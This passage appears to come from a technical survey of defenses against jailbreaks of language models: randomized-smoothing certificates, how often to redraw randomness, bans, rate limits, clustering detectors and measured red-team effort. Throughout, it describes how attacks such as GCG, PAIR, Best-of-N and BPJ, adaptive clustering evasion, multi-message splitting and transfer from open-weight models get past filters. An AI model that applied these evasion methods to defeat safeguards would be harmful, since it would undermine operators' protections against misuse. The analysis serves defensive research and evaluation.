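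The theorem describes a vote over infinitely many copies, but a real system has to estimate p_A from a sample. To show with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 99%, an operator needs 688 copies that all get the same label. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) point out in *Breaking the Assumptions* that very small votes can't certify anything. By their standard of 95% confidence, a unanimous vote needs at least six copies to establish that the winning label has a true majority.

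Language models raise two further problems. First, their outputs are texts rather than labels, so a vote can't count them directly. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues solve this by sorting answers into categories such as harmful and harmless and smoothing over the categories. Second, an operator can't add a little Gaussian noise to a word, so text defenses change, remove or reword parts of the prompt instead.

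### SmoothLLM

The best-known text defense of this kind is SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, built on the observation that the suffixes found by GCG stop working when a few of their characters change. For each prompt, the system does the following:

1. It makes N copies and randomly changes q% of the characters in each, by replacing scattered characters, inserting new ones or overwriting one continuous stretch.
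2. It gets the model's answer to each copy.
3. It uses a judge to decide which answers count as jailbroken, and takes a majority vote.
4. It returns a randomly chosen answer from the winning side.

SmoothLLM therefore returns a jailbroken answer if the judge flags most of the answers as jailbroken. If the judge could reliably recognize harm, the operator could block those answers instead. But many judges only check for refusal phrases, which doesn't distinguish a harmful answer from a useful answer to a harmless question.

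Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. With scattered replacements and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. Even two copies with 10% of the characters replaced reduced the success rate to 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2. The defense was less effective against PAIR, which writes ordinary sentences. It halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it reduced the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

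Robey and colleagues also tested an adaptive version of GCG and found it no stronger than the original. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM does not provide, so they ran the attack on a substitute that adds noise to tokens, then used the resulting attacks on SmoothLLM. The test is weak evidence about attackers who search without gradients.

The noise also makes ordinary answers worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies reduced Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that avoids much of this loss by answering the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. As described, this would undo the defense, because when the noise stops an attack on the copies, the model would then answer the original prompt, where the attack still works.

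The SmoothLLM paper argues that most of the computation falls to the attacker, since GCG makes about 256,000 queries to find one suffix and SmoothLLM usually makes no more than 20 to stop it. The paper puts the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, but with 10 or 20 copies it is closer to four. The comparison also leaves out that the attacker searches once for a suffix that may work many times, while the operator has to run the extra copies on every request, including harmless ones.

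### How many changed characters stop an attack

SmoothLLM's certificate depends on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues call a suffix "k-unstable" if it fails whenever at least k of its characters have changed and works whenever fewer have. The chance that noise defeats the attack on one copy, α, is then the chance that at least k of the changed characters are in the suffix. For a prompt of m characters with a suffix of s characters, M random replacements and an alphabet of v characters,

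α = Σ [C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) ÷ C(m, M)] × B(i), for i = k to the smaller of M and s

The first part is the chance that exactly i replacements fall in the suffix. A random replacement can pick the same character again, so B(i) is the chance that at least k of those i replacements change the character. The chance that the vote stops the attack follows from the same kind of sum as above, with ties counted as refusals.

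The table applies this to the average lengths Robey and colleagues report for Llama 2 (168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix), with an alphabet of 100 characters and ten copies.

| Characters replaced | k | Attack fails on one copy | Vote stops the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 50% | 62% |
| 10% | 5 | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 5% | 8 | 0.8% | practically never |
| 10% | 8 | 78% | 99% |

A small error in k can therefore be the difference between near-certain protection and none. At 5% noise, an attack that still works with seven characters changed succeeds against almost every copy. A single noisy copy would have had a small chance of stopping it, but the vote removes that chance.

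Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether real attacks have such a sharp limit. They changed more and more characters in GCG suffixes and measured how often the attacks still worked on Llama 2. The success rate fell gradually, and they fitted it with

ASR(k) = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

According to this formula, 4.4% of attacks survive six changed characters, and 1.3% survive however many characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replace the strict assumption with a looser one. A suffix is "(k, ε)-unstable" if, once at least k characters have changed, it still succeeds with probability at most ε. The chance that one copy defeats the attack is then at least

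α ≥ (1 − ε) × (chance that at least k replacements fall in the suffix)

In their worked example, an organization wants a 95% chance of stopping GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts ε = 5%, for which the fitted formula gives k = 6. For a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix and 10% noise, at least six of the 24 replacements fall in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so α is at least 92.9%. They recommend ten copies, but by their own formula three are enough to stop the attack at least 98.6% of the time.

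The looser certificate requires each suffix to fail at least 95% of the time, but the fitted formula gives only an average over many suffixes. The average would be the same if 5% of the suffixes worked despite any amount of noise and the rest always failed. Voting would then leave the ASR at 5% however many copies were used, although the certificate for ten copies puts it near 0.002%. To use the certificate safely, an operator would have to measure how ε varies between prompts. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the noise, and they tested only models with 7 billion parameters.

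### Smoothing by rewording

Changing characters does little to disrupt a jailbreak that works through its meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes SemanticSmooth, which rewords each copy instead. The rewording is meant to keep the request but remove whatever made the attack work. SemanticSmooth can correct the spelling, change verb tenses, substitute synonyms, translate, summarize, paraphrase or reformat the prompt, and a small neural network can choose the change that suits each input. It then takes a vote over the answers.

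Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. Their system damages characters or words in each copy, then rewords the copy into normal text. If most copies get an answer rather than a refusal, the system answers the original prompt, which preserves the quality of ordinary answers. They compared the defenses on several models, including GPT-3.5. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that collects and combines jailbreak strategies. The last column shows how often the model followed all the instructions in a harmless request.

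| Defense on GPT-3.5 | PAIR | PAIR, adapted to the defense | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | – | 64% | 63.2% |
| SmoothLLM | 34% | 40% | 56% | 44.0% |
| SemanticSmooth | 24% | 22% | 38% | 58.7% |
| Disrupt and rectify | 12% | 16% | 31% | 61.2% |

Rewording clearly worked better than random character changes, both at stopping attacks and at preserving ordinary answers. But the adapted attack was a weak test. It did slightly worse against SemanticSmooth than the unadapted attack, even though an attacker who knows the defense can always reuse the unadapted prompts. The PAIR results are all even percentages, which suggests they come from 50 requests. If so, a two-point difference is a single request.

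Ten copies took 7.7 seconds per request, compared with 0.7 seconds for one. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and were almost as effective against GCG on Llama 2, where the attack success rate fell from 49.4% to at most 1%.

Lin and colleagues call their defense guaranteed because of a theorem about voting. To stop an attack with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough for each copy to get a refusal with probability

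α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) ÷ 2N)

With ten copies and a target of 95%, the theorem requires the model to refuse 89% of the copies. Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, but an exact binomial calculation shows that 70% is enough. As the number of copies grows, the requirement approaches 50% but never falls below it. The theorem therefore guarantees success only for prompts that the model already refuses on most copies, and it gives the operator no way to identify those prompts. To calculate how much noise is needed, Lin and colleagues also assume, without proof, that refusals increase at least in proportion to the noise.

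### Votes that went the attacker's way

In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026) tested SmoothLLM against fluent jailbreaks, using six copies of each prompt with 10% of the characters replaced. They tried up to five prompts for each of 100 requests and counted a success if any prompt worked.

| Model | No defense | Filter for unnatural text | SmoothLLM |
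|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 86% | 85% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 88% | 84% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 96% | 97% | 92% |

On Llama-3-8B, SmoothLLM seems to have helped the attack. Dumitrescu and colleagues conclude that their attack uses weaknesses that remain when SmoothLLM changes characters in the prompt. That would explain why the defense didn't lower the attack success rate, but not why the rate rose.

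Voting could explain the increase in ASR from 86% to 95%. Suppose each request had one strong prompt, which worked 86% of the time, and four useless ones. If the noise made no difference, the strong prompt would win at least four of six votes 96% of the time, close to the measured 95%. This explanation depends on how unequal the five prompts were. If all five worked equally well, each would need a success rate of only 33% to reach an ASR of 86%, and voting would have reduced the ASR to 38%.

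Another possible explanation is that the noise itself made refusals less likely, since models see little garbled text in safety training. The judge inside the defense may also have mistaken harmless replies for jailbreaks. Robey and colleagues noticed that models sometimes respond to a badly garbled prompt by pointing out that it is not a valid question, and that some judges count this as a jailbreak. Chance may also have contributed. A filter can only block prompts, so the rise from 84% to 88% on Gemini must come from ordinary variation between runs, and the nine-point rise on Llama-3-8B is only about twice as large.

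Pratap and colleagues also found mixed results. They collected 100 role-play scenarios and other fluent jailbreaks from over 40 public sources and tested them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Four of the models refused every prompt even without a defense, so the table shows the other two and the average of all six. Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of the tokens in each copy, has the model fill in the gaps and takes a vote.

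| Defense | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| SemanticSmooth | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |

Pratap and colleagues conclude that no defense gave consistent protection and that the choice of model mattered much more, and the averages support this. They also attribute the rise in ASR on Phi-4 to SmoothLLM itself, which is less certain. In the same experiment, DeepSeek-R1's ASR rose from zero to 11% under a defense that only blocks prompts. That defense could not have caused harmful answers, so the rise must come from the models' random sampling or the judge. The 14-point rise on Phi-4 is not much larger and may have the same cause.

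On Granite, however, the attack success rate fell from 56% to 28%, which is unlikely to be chance. This goes against Pratap and colleagues' prediction that a model would rebuild a fluent attack when it filled in the gaps. Smoothing can evidently help against fluent jailbreaks on some models, but it is hard to predict which ones.

### Certificates for changed tokens

Newer certificates are based on the number of changed tokens and don't depend on how fragile a particular attack is. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, propose Certified Semantic Smoothing. For each copy, the system hides a random subset of the user's tokens from the model but keeps the whole system prompt. It doesn't reword anything, despite the method's name. The model judges from each copy whether the request is harmful, and the system takes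 a vote over those judgments. Cheng and colleagues also train the model to recognize harmful requests when many of the tokens are missing.

If an attacker has changed r tokens, a copy that hides all of them is identical to the same copy of the original request, so the attacker can't influence its vote. For a request of n tokens of which each copy keeps k, the share of such copies is

ρ = C(n − r, k) ÷ C(n, k)

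In the worst case, the attacker controls all the other votes. This can take 1 − ρ away from the leading side and add as much to the other side, so the decision is safe if

p_A − p_B > 2 × (1 − ρ)

Cheng and colleagues derive this condition in their proof, but their theorem requires only a margin greater than 1 − 2ρ, which is much easier to meet. The difference matters because if each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a changed token appears in 70% of the copies, which is enough to decide the vote. No certificate of this kind is then possible, even against a change to one token.

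The next table compares the reported median radius with the largest radius the proof's condition allows, assuming a unanimous vote. The last column is the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

| Tokens kept | Reported radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 tokens | 1 token | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 tokens | none | 65.8% |
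| 70% | 8 tokens | none | 67.9% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70% of the tokens, which preserves nearly all of the model's ability, but their own proof gives no certificate at that level. Getting one would require hiding so many tokens that the model would become far less useful. They ran 100,000 copies to estimate the margins, and the full set of experiments took about 450 hours of computing time on high-end graphics chips.

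The measured results don't depend on the theorem. With 70% of the tokens kept, GCG's attack success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while accuracy on harmless tasks fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%. With SmoothLLM, accuracy was 74.3%. The defense may work well against the attacks tested, but operators should treat it like any other defense without a proof.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports much smaller radii for a defense that adds noise to the prompt and has a language model clean it up before the main model reads it. Its certificates cover, on average, 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt or an added suffix of 6.41 tokens. GCG suffixes are typically around 20 tokens long, so many real attacks would fall outside the guarantee. The paper also reports that a stronger attack with access to the model's weights reduced the robustness of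 most typical defenses to nearly zero.

Counting replaced tokens treats every replacement as equally serious, whether the attacker swaps "big" for "large" or for a random string. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) also measures how far each change moves the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The method combines the two kinds of smoothing by keeping a random subset of the tokens and adding Gaussian noise to their embeddings. To cover an added suffix, it pads the prompt with dummy tokens so that the attacker's additions count as replacements. The certificate holds for any suffix up to a length fixed in advance.

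These certificates differ in what they cover and in what the operator has to assume or pay:

| Certificate | Changes covered | Size | Main condition or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, images | small changes to all pixels | 1.16 in the example above | hundreds of copies or more |
| SmoothLLM | an added suffix | any, if the suffix is fragile enough | assumes that k changed characters stop the attack |
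| Kumarappan and Mehrotra | an added suffix | any, if the suffix is fragile enough | ε has to hold for every suffix |
| Certified Semantic Smoothing | replaced tokens | at most 1 with 30% of tokens kept | 100,000 copies and lower accuracy |
| *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* | replaced tokens or a suffix | 2.02 or 6.41 tokens on average | a second model cleans up each copy |
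| Discrete-continuous smoothing | replaced tokens, weighted by distance, or a suffix | up to a chosen suffix length | noise inside the model, so the operator needs its weights |

### A new request with the same meaning

A certificate covers only variants close to one particular request. Suppose the system refuses a harmful request of 40 tokens, and a certificate guarantees that it will still refuse if any two tokens are replaced. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that covers about 8 trillion variants, but nearly all of them contain random words that no attacker would use. A simple paraphrase that changes 20 tokens is far outside the certified area, so the guarantee doesn't apply to an attacker who rewords the request this way.

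The operator could certify each new request as it arrives, but this would not solve the problem. If the model complies with a role-play scenario on 95% of the copies, the procedure would certify that the model will comply even if the scenario changes slightly.

Pratap and colleagues make the same point with SmoothLLM's formula. In a fluent jailbreak, the attack is the whole text rather than a suffix, and changing a few characters does not change what the text means. The number of changes needed to stop it, k, is larger than the number the defense makes, so α is close to zero and the certificate provides no guarantee. An attacker can also split a harmful request into several harmless-looking messages. When Pratap and colleagues tested this with up to four messages and a separate program monitoring the conversation, the average ASR over the six models was 42.1%. The method succeeded at least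 once on each of the four models that had refused every attack made in a single message.

Making the radius larger would not fully solve the problem either, because changing one word can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, as with "How do I make this poison?" and "How do I treat this poison?" A system certified to give the same decision on both would have to refuse the second or answer the first. Distance in tokens is a poor measure of distance in meaning, and a certificate for meaning would need a precise definition of which requests count as the same.

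### Attacks on the noise itself

Every certificate also assumes that the random numbers come from the right distribution. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes two attacks on randomized smoothing that require influence over the random number generator. The subtler one changes one bit in every 64. The standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency, run at their default settings, did not detect either attack.

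Bad noise could produce a false certificate. Suppose an operator believes the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, but an attacker has reduced it to 0.25. If 99% of the copies get the same label, the operator calculates a radius of 1.16, while the true radius is 0.58. The weaker noise also makes the copies agree more often, so the system looks safer than before.

Few attackers can tamper with an operator's random number generator, and those who can may have easier ways to attack the service, such as changing its filters directly. But ordinary tests might catch changed filters and miss a faulty generator, because it could affect only the guarantee and leave the answers looking normal.

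## How often to redraw, and what a failed attempt costs the attacker

A vote over noisy copies makes harmful answers rarer, but an attacker who resends a prompt gets a new vote each time unless the operator reuses the noise. How much resending helps the attacker depends on how long the operator keeps each draw of the noise and on what happens to the attacker after a failed attempt.

### The same defense on different schedules

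An operator can make a new random draw for each request, account or deployment, or compute each draw from a secret key and the text of the request. Suppose that 1% of a defense's possible draws let any given prompt through, and that different wordings succeed or fail independently. The table shows the chance of at least one success for three attackers, each with a single account.

| The draw changes with | Same prompt, 100 times | 100 different wordings | Prompt that worked on another account, one try |
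|---|---|---|---|
| each request | 63% | 63% | 1% |
| each account | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| each deployment | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| the text of the request | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| the text or the account | 1% | 63% | 1% |

The redraw schedule matters most to attackers who resend or reuse a prompt. For an attacker who rewords the request, the 63% figure is too high if the draw stays the same for a whole account or deployment. Similar wordings tend to succeed or fail together under a single system prompt, so 100 of them give a lower chance of at least one success than 100 independent attempts would. If the draw depends on the text, each wording gets its own draw, which removes this obstacle for the attacker.

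If the operator uses one draw for the whole deployment, an attacker who finds a working prompt can share it with everyone until the operator changes the draw. But the operator can test that draw before release and discard it if it is weak. Fresh draws make shared prompts unreliable, although their success rate rarely falls as low as 1%. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again at temperature 1, the prompts worked 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model.

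Davies and colleagues mention a preliminary finding by Anthropic that randomly serving one of two similarly trained filters may improve robustness, even though each is vulnerable on its own. They don't say how often the filter was redrawn. If the server picks a filter at random for each request, a prompt that beats only one filter gets through after two tries on average, but the attacker gets inconsistent feedback while searching for it. If the server picks one filter for each account, the search is easier, but the finished prompt may fail on half of other accounts.

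### A seed computed from the request

The same seed always leads to the same random choices. An operator can compute the seed from each request as follows:

1. The operator creates a long random key once and keeps it secret.
2. For each request, the server combines the key with everything the user has sent in the conversation. It runs the result through a keyed hash, a function that turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without the key.
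3. The server uses that number as the seed for every random choice about the request, including the system prompt, any added noise and the tokens.

With a pool of 100 system prompts, for example, a request might get prompt 37 every time anyone sends it, while the same request with one extra space might get prompt 81. An attacker therefore gains nothing by resending a request, apart from small rounding differences between machines, but can get the equivalent of a fresh draw by changing a single character.

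An attacker who knows this can send 100 copies with trivial differences and get 100 draws. Once one copy works, it keeps working for anyone who sends exactly that text, so fresh draws would have served the operator better against this attacker. Adding the account number to the hash limits the successful text to one account. Changing the key every day makes the successful text expire, but it also gives an attacker who resends the same prompt one new draw a day, which leads to a success after 100 days on average.

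The key has to stay secret because an attacker who had it could calculate the seeds privately and send only a wording with a favorable draw. Similarly, Lucas and colleagues point out that a randomized smoothing certificate no longer holds if the attacker knows the fixed seed, because the attacker can design the input for the noise that seed produces.

Attackers who improve a prompt step by step can average out fresh noise by sending each version several times. Computing the seed from the text prevents this, because every repetition gives the same result. Attackers would have to test a set of near-copies of each version instead, which takes little extra effort if trivial changes don't affect how the model understands the prompt.

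### Putting requests into a standard form

The operator can put each request into a standard form before computing the seed, for instance by converting capitals to lower case and removing extra spaces. Requests that differ only in these ways then share a draw, so an attacker can't get a new one by making such changes.

But if the model still reads the original text, its answer can change even when the seed doesn't. Giving the model the standardized text prevents this but loses information. Spaces and capitals matter in some programming languages, and correcting spelling would ruin a question about spelling.

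Simple rules also miss most variation, as Zhang and colleagues found with the Best-of-N attack. An operator could have a language model briefly summarize each request's meaning. But any such method must put some similar requests into different groups, and if each draw has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs only about 100 groups on average.

### How bans change the number of accounts

Suppose the service bans an account after b blocked tries. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the attacker needs on average

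1 ÷ (1 − (1 − p)^b)

accounts. With p = 1% and a ban after ten blocked tries, an account succeeds before the ban 9.6% of the time, so the attacker needs about 10.5 accounts.

If each account keeps one draw for a repeated prompt, the last nine of its ten tries only repeat the first. Each account then succeeds with probability 1%, so the attacker needs about 100 accounts. An attacker who knows this would send the prompt only once from each account and never trigger the ban, but would still need about as many accounts.

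Rewriting the prompt removes most of this difference. How much depends on how many independent chances the ten tries amount to:

| Independent chances per account | Accounts needed on average |
|---|---|
| 1 (the same prompt ten times) | 100 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 10 (ten unrelated wordings) | 10.5 |

The protection also depends on how hard it is to get another account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) counts bans as time lost by the attacker. Its hypothetical developer checks users' identities, suspends and then bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. One group of testers attacks the system without being locked out, but learns when a ban would have happened. A separate group measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and the developer adds that time to the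 first group's attack time for every ban.

If a new account took two hours to obtain, the attacker with fresh draws would spend about 21 hours obtaining accounts, and the attacker who resends a prompt against per-account draws would spend about 200 hours. Both figures would be close to zero if accounts were free and required no identity checks. Clymer and colleagues separate the two tests partly because constant bans would leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic.

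### Rate limits

A rate limit slows an attacker but doesn't change how many tries the attack needs, so it works best against attacks that need many queries. Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ), by Davies and colleagues, used 660,000 queries against the filter on Claude Sonnet 4.5, at a total cost of $330, or a twentieth of a cent each. A limit of 1,000 requests per account per day would not slow an attack that needs 100 tries. It would make the BPJ search take 660 days with one account, but less than a week with 100 accounts.

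Bans would have been a much greater obstacle. If the filter blocked half of those queries and the service banned each account after ten blocks, the search would use up 33,000 accounts. The researchers avoided this because their accounts were exempt from bans.

### Detecting similar requests

An attacker who spreads a search over many accounts can stay below every per-account limit. To catch this, the operator must compare requests across accounts. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tests a defense that adds such a comparison to an ordinary filter. The defense groups requests with similar content, whoever sent them. Once a group has five different requests, a language model checks whether up to eight of them, taken together, look like an attack. If they do, the service blocks every later request that falls into the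 group.

The table shows how many of 35 harmful requests got past the defense. The researchers did not check whether a model would have answered them.

| Attack | Most queries per request | Filter alone | With grouping | Attack adapted to grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPJ | 250,000 | 77% | 0% | 97% to 100% |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 4,800 | 60% | 11% | – |

Grouping queries nearly stopped the unadapted attacks without any information about accounts. One type of adapted attack kept its queries from forming groups, while another misled the model that judged them. These attacks did even better than the original ones against the filter alone, probably because the text they added also confused the filter.

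A second version of the defense also grouped requests by meaning, using neutral summaries similar to the standard form described above. An adapted attack still got 94% of the harmful requests through.

Keeping the defense's settings secret, or changing them at random, would probably add little protection. In tests with 13 harmful requests, the defense examined groups of five members, while the attacker's assumed group size varied from 2 to 20. The attack succeeded on all 13 requests for every assumed size except one, where it succeeded on 12. When the attacker guessed wrong about how similar two requests had to be, the success rate was between 77% and 100%, and the median number of queries ranged from 1,000 to 3,200.

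According to Sabolić and colleagues, a 2019 detector for image classifiers flagged users whose new image was too close to their earlier ones, and in 2022 Blacklight extended the comparison to all users. An adaptive attack broke these defenses in 2023. Detecting attacks on language models is harder because ordinary users also send many similar requests, so similarity alone isn't suspicious.

The defense blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, compared with 0.35% for the filter alone. If the service also banned accounts after ten blocks, an ordinary user would reach the limit after about 290 requests on average instead of 2,900. Attackers can deliberately increase the share of harmless requests that are blocked. With 250 queries, 0.1% of all traffic, they got enough harmless groups blocked to raise it by 5.2 percentage points.

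These figures come from a version of the defense that the researchers built from general-purpose models. A company that trained its own detector might do better. A better prompt for the filter reduced the success rate of an improved PAIR attack from about 26% to zero on 15 requests, although the version that avoids forming groups still reached 87%.

The defense doesn't count exact copies of a request as new members of a group. That is reasonable if the filter always gives the same verdict, because resending is then pointless. But if the operator added fresh randomness to the filter, an attacker could resend one prompt indefinitely without ever forming a group of five. Computing the seed from the request would make exact copies useless again, so the detector would only have to handle variants.

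### Measured effort against deployed filters

Several groups have measured how much work it takes to defeat the filters on leading models. Most look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for most or all questions in a dangerous field.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's filters for content about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, estimates that testers spent 4,720 hours trying to break an early version (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). In a later public test with a reward of up to $15,000, participants spent about 3,700 hours over seven days and held more than 300,000 chats. According to Davies and colleagues, four participants got harmful answers to all eight test questions, but only one had a fully universal jailbreak.

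Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs of these filters in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and offered top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted an attack as serious if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Filter design | Attempts | Serious attacks | Attempts per serious attack |
|---|---|---|---|
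| Separate checks of request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| Answer checked together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| The same in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

In about 1,736 hours of work on the production version, testers found one serious attack, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreaks. The trend is encouraging, but the last row depends on that single attack. Even if the production version were no harder to break than the first design, testers would have a 12% chance of finding at most one serious attack in 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues also note that experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

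Specialists need far fewer hours than a crowd. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time the UK AI Security Institute needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. UKTN (2025) describes the institute's results as a roughly 40-fold improvement, but every system tested was still vulnerable. In May 2026, the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). These times are hard to compare with public contest totals, which include the hours of participants who found nothing.

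Other estimates are in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organization FAR.AI, found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The cost differed more than a hundredfold among the four models tested. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has since gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so the high cost did not keep attackers out. Prizes can also pay for a long search. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the contest offers $300,000 in prizes.

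BPJ's queries cost $330, far less than these sums, but that figure excludes months of research and development. Much of an attack's cost can come before the first query, and bans and rate limits don't increase that part. None of these tests compared redraw schedules, so they measure the strength of the whole defense without isolating the effect of randomness.

### When a failed try raises an alarm

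Extra tries are worth little if the first failure gives the attacker away, as a crash may after a wrong memory guess. Suppose each failed try has a chance a of raising an alarm that ends the whole attack. With fresh draws, the attacker succeeds before the first alarm with probability

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × a)

For p = 1%, this gives:

| Chance that a failure raises the alarm | Chance of success before the alarm |
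|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

An attacker who resends the same prompt against a frozen draw has a 1% chance of success in every row. Fresh draws therefore give this attacker no advantage if every failure raises the alarm, but a large one if failures usually go unnoticed. An attacker who sends hidden instructions to one company's email assistant might gain no advantage, if a failed attempt alerts the security staff. An attacker on a public chatbot is usually closer to the case where failures go unnoticed, because a single refusal is not unusual and a ban ends only one account.

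A transfer attacker avoids setting off alarms by testing prompts on a private copy of an open-weight model and sending only the finished prompt to the service. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that worked directly on leading systems. If such a prompt succeeds on 30% of fresh draws and the service closes an account after ten blocked tries, the attacker has a 97% chance of succeeding before losing the first account.

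Many users can do something similar without a private copy. If 100 people each send a prompt once, each with a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and nobody comes close to a ban. With fresh draws, the successful prompt may well fail for the next person who tries it. If the whole deployment shares one draw and the 100 people try different prompts, the first prompt that works will work for all of them.

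## What randomness costs in reproducibility

When a model samples a new answer each time, a prompt that got a harmful answer once may fail the next time. This hinders attackers who share prompts, but it also makes it harder for operators to investigate the harmful answer and for testers to check whether a fix worked. Some of this variation remains even on services that try to remove all randomness.

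### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model calculates its token scores from very long sums, so a different order gives slightly different scores.

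The variation in a model's output comes mainly from the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches, and batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. A user can't see those other requests, so the variation looks random. Engineers often blamed parallel hardware, on the theory that the order of additions depends on which part of a chip finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is not the main cause, since a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time.

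The lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

That pattern is typical. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they rarely agreed again. Rounding changes which token is chosen only when two tokens are nearly tied, but every later token depends on that choice.

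Changing the hardware has similar effects. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size at temperature 0. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% in that study, and answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers in the calculations made the results much more consistent.

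Average scores can hide this variation. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave a Qwen3 model 1,319 school mathematics problems under three server loads. The text of the answer changed on 790 problems and the final result changed on 33, but overall accuracy changed by only 0.3 percentage points.

### The price of identical answers

Batch-invariant software always adds numbers in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. With this software, all 1,000 of the lab's answers about Feynman were identical. The table compares how long normal serving, batch-invariant software and newer methods took in the same tests.

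| Test | Batch-invariant software | Newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short answers | 1.6 times as long | – |
| LMSYS, average of several workloads | 1.3 times | – |
| Gond and colleagues, 11 requests at once | 2.2 times | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, one token for each of 32 requests | 4.6 times | 1.7 times |
| Xin and colleagues, range over models and workloads | 1.67 to 10.3 times | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

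The 1.3 figure comes from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In Gond and colleagues' test, only one of the 11 requests needed a reproducible answer, but it forced the whole batch to use the slower software.

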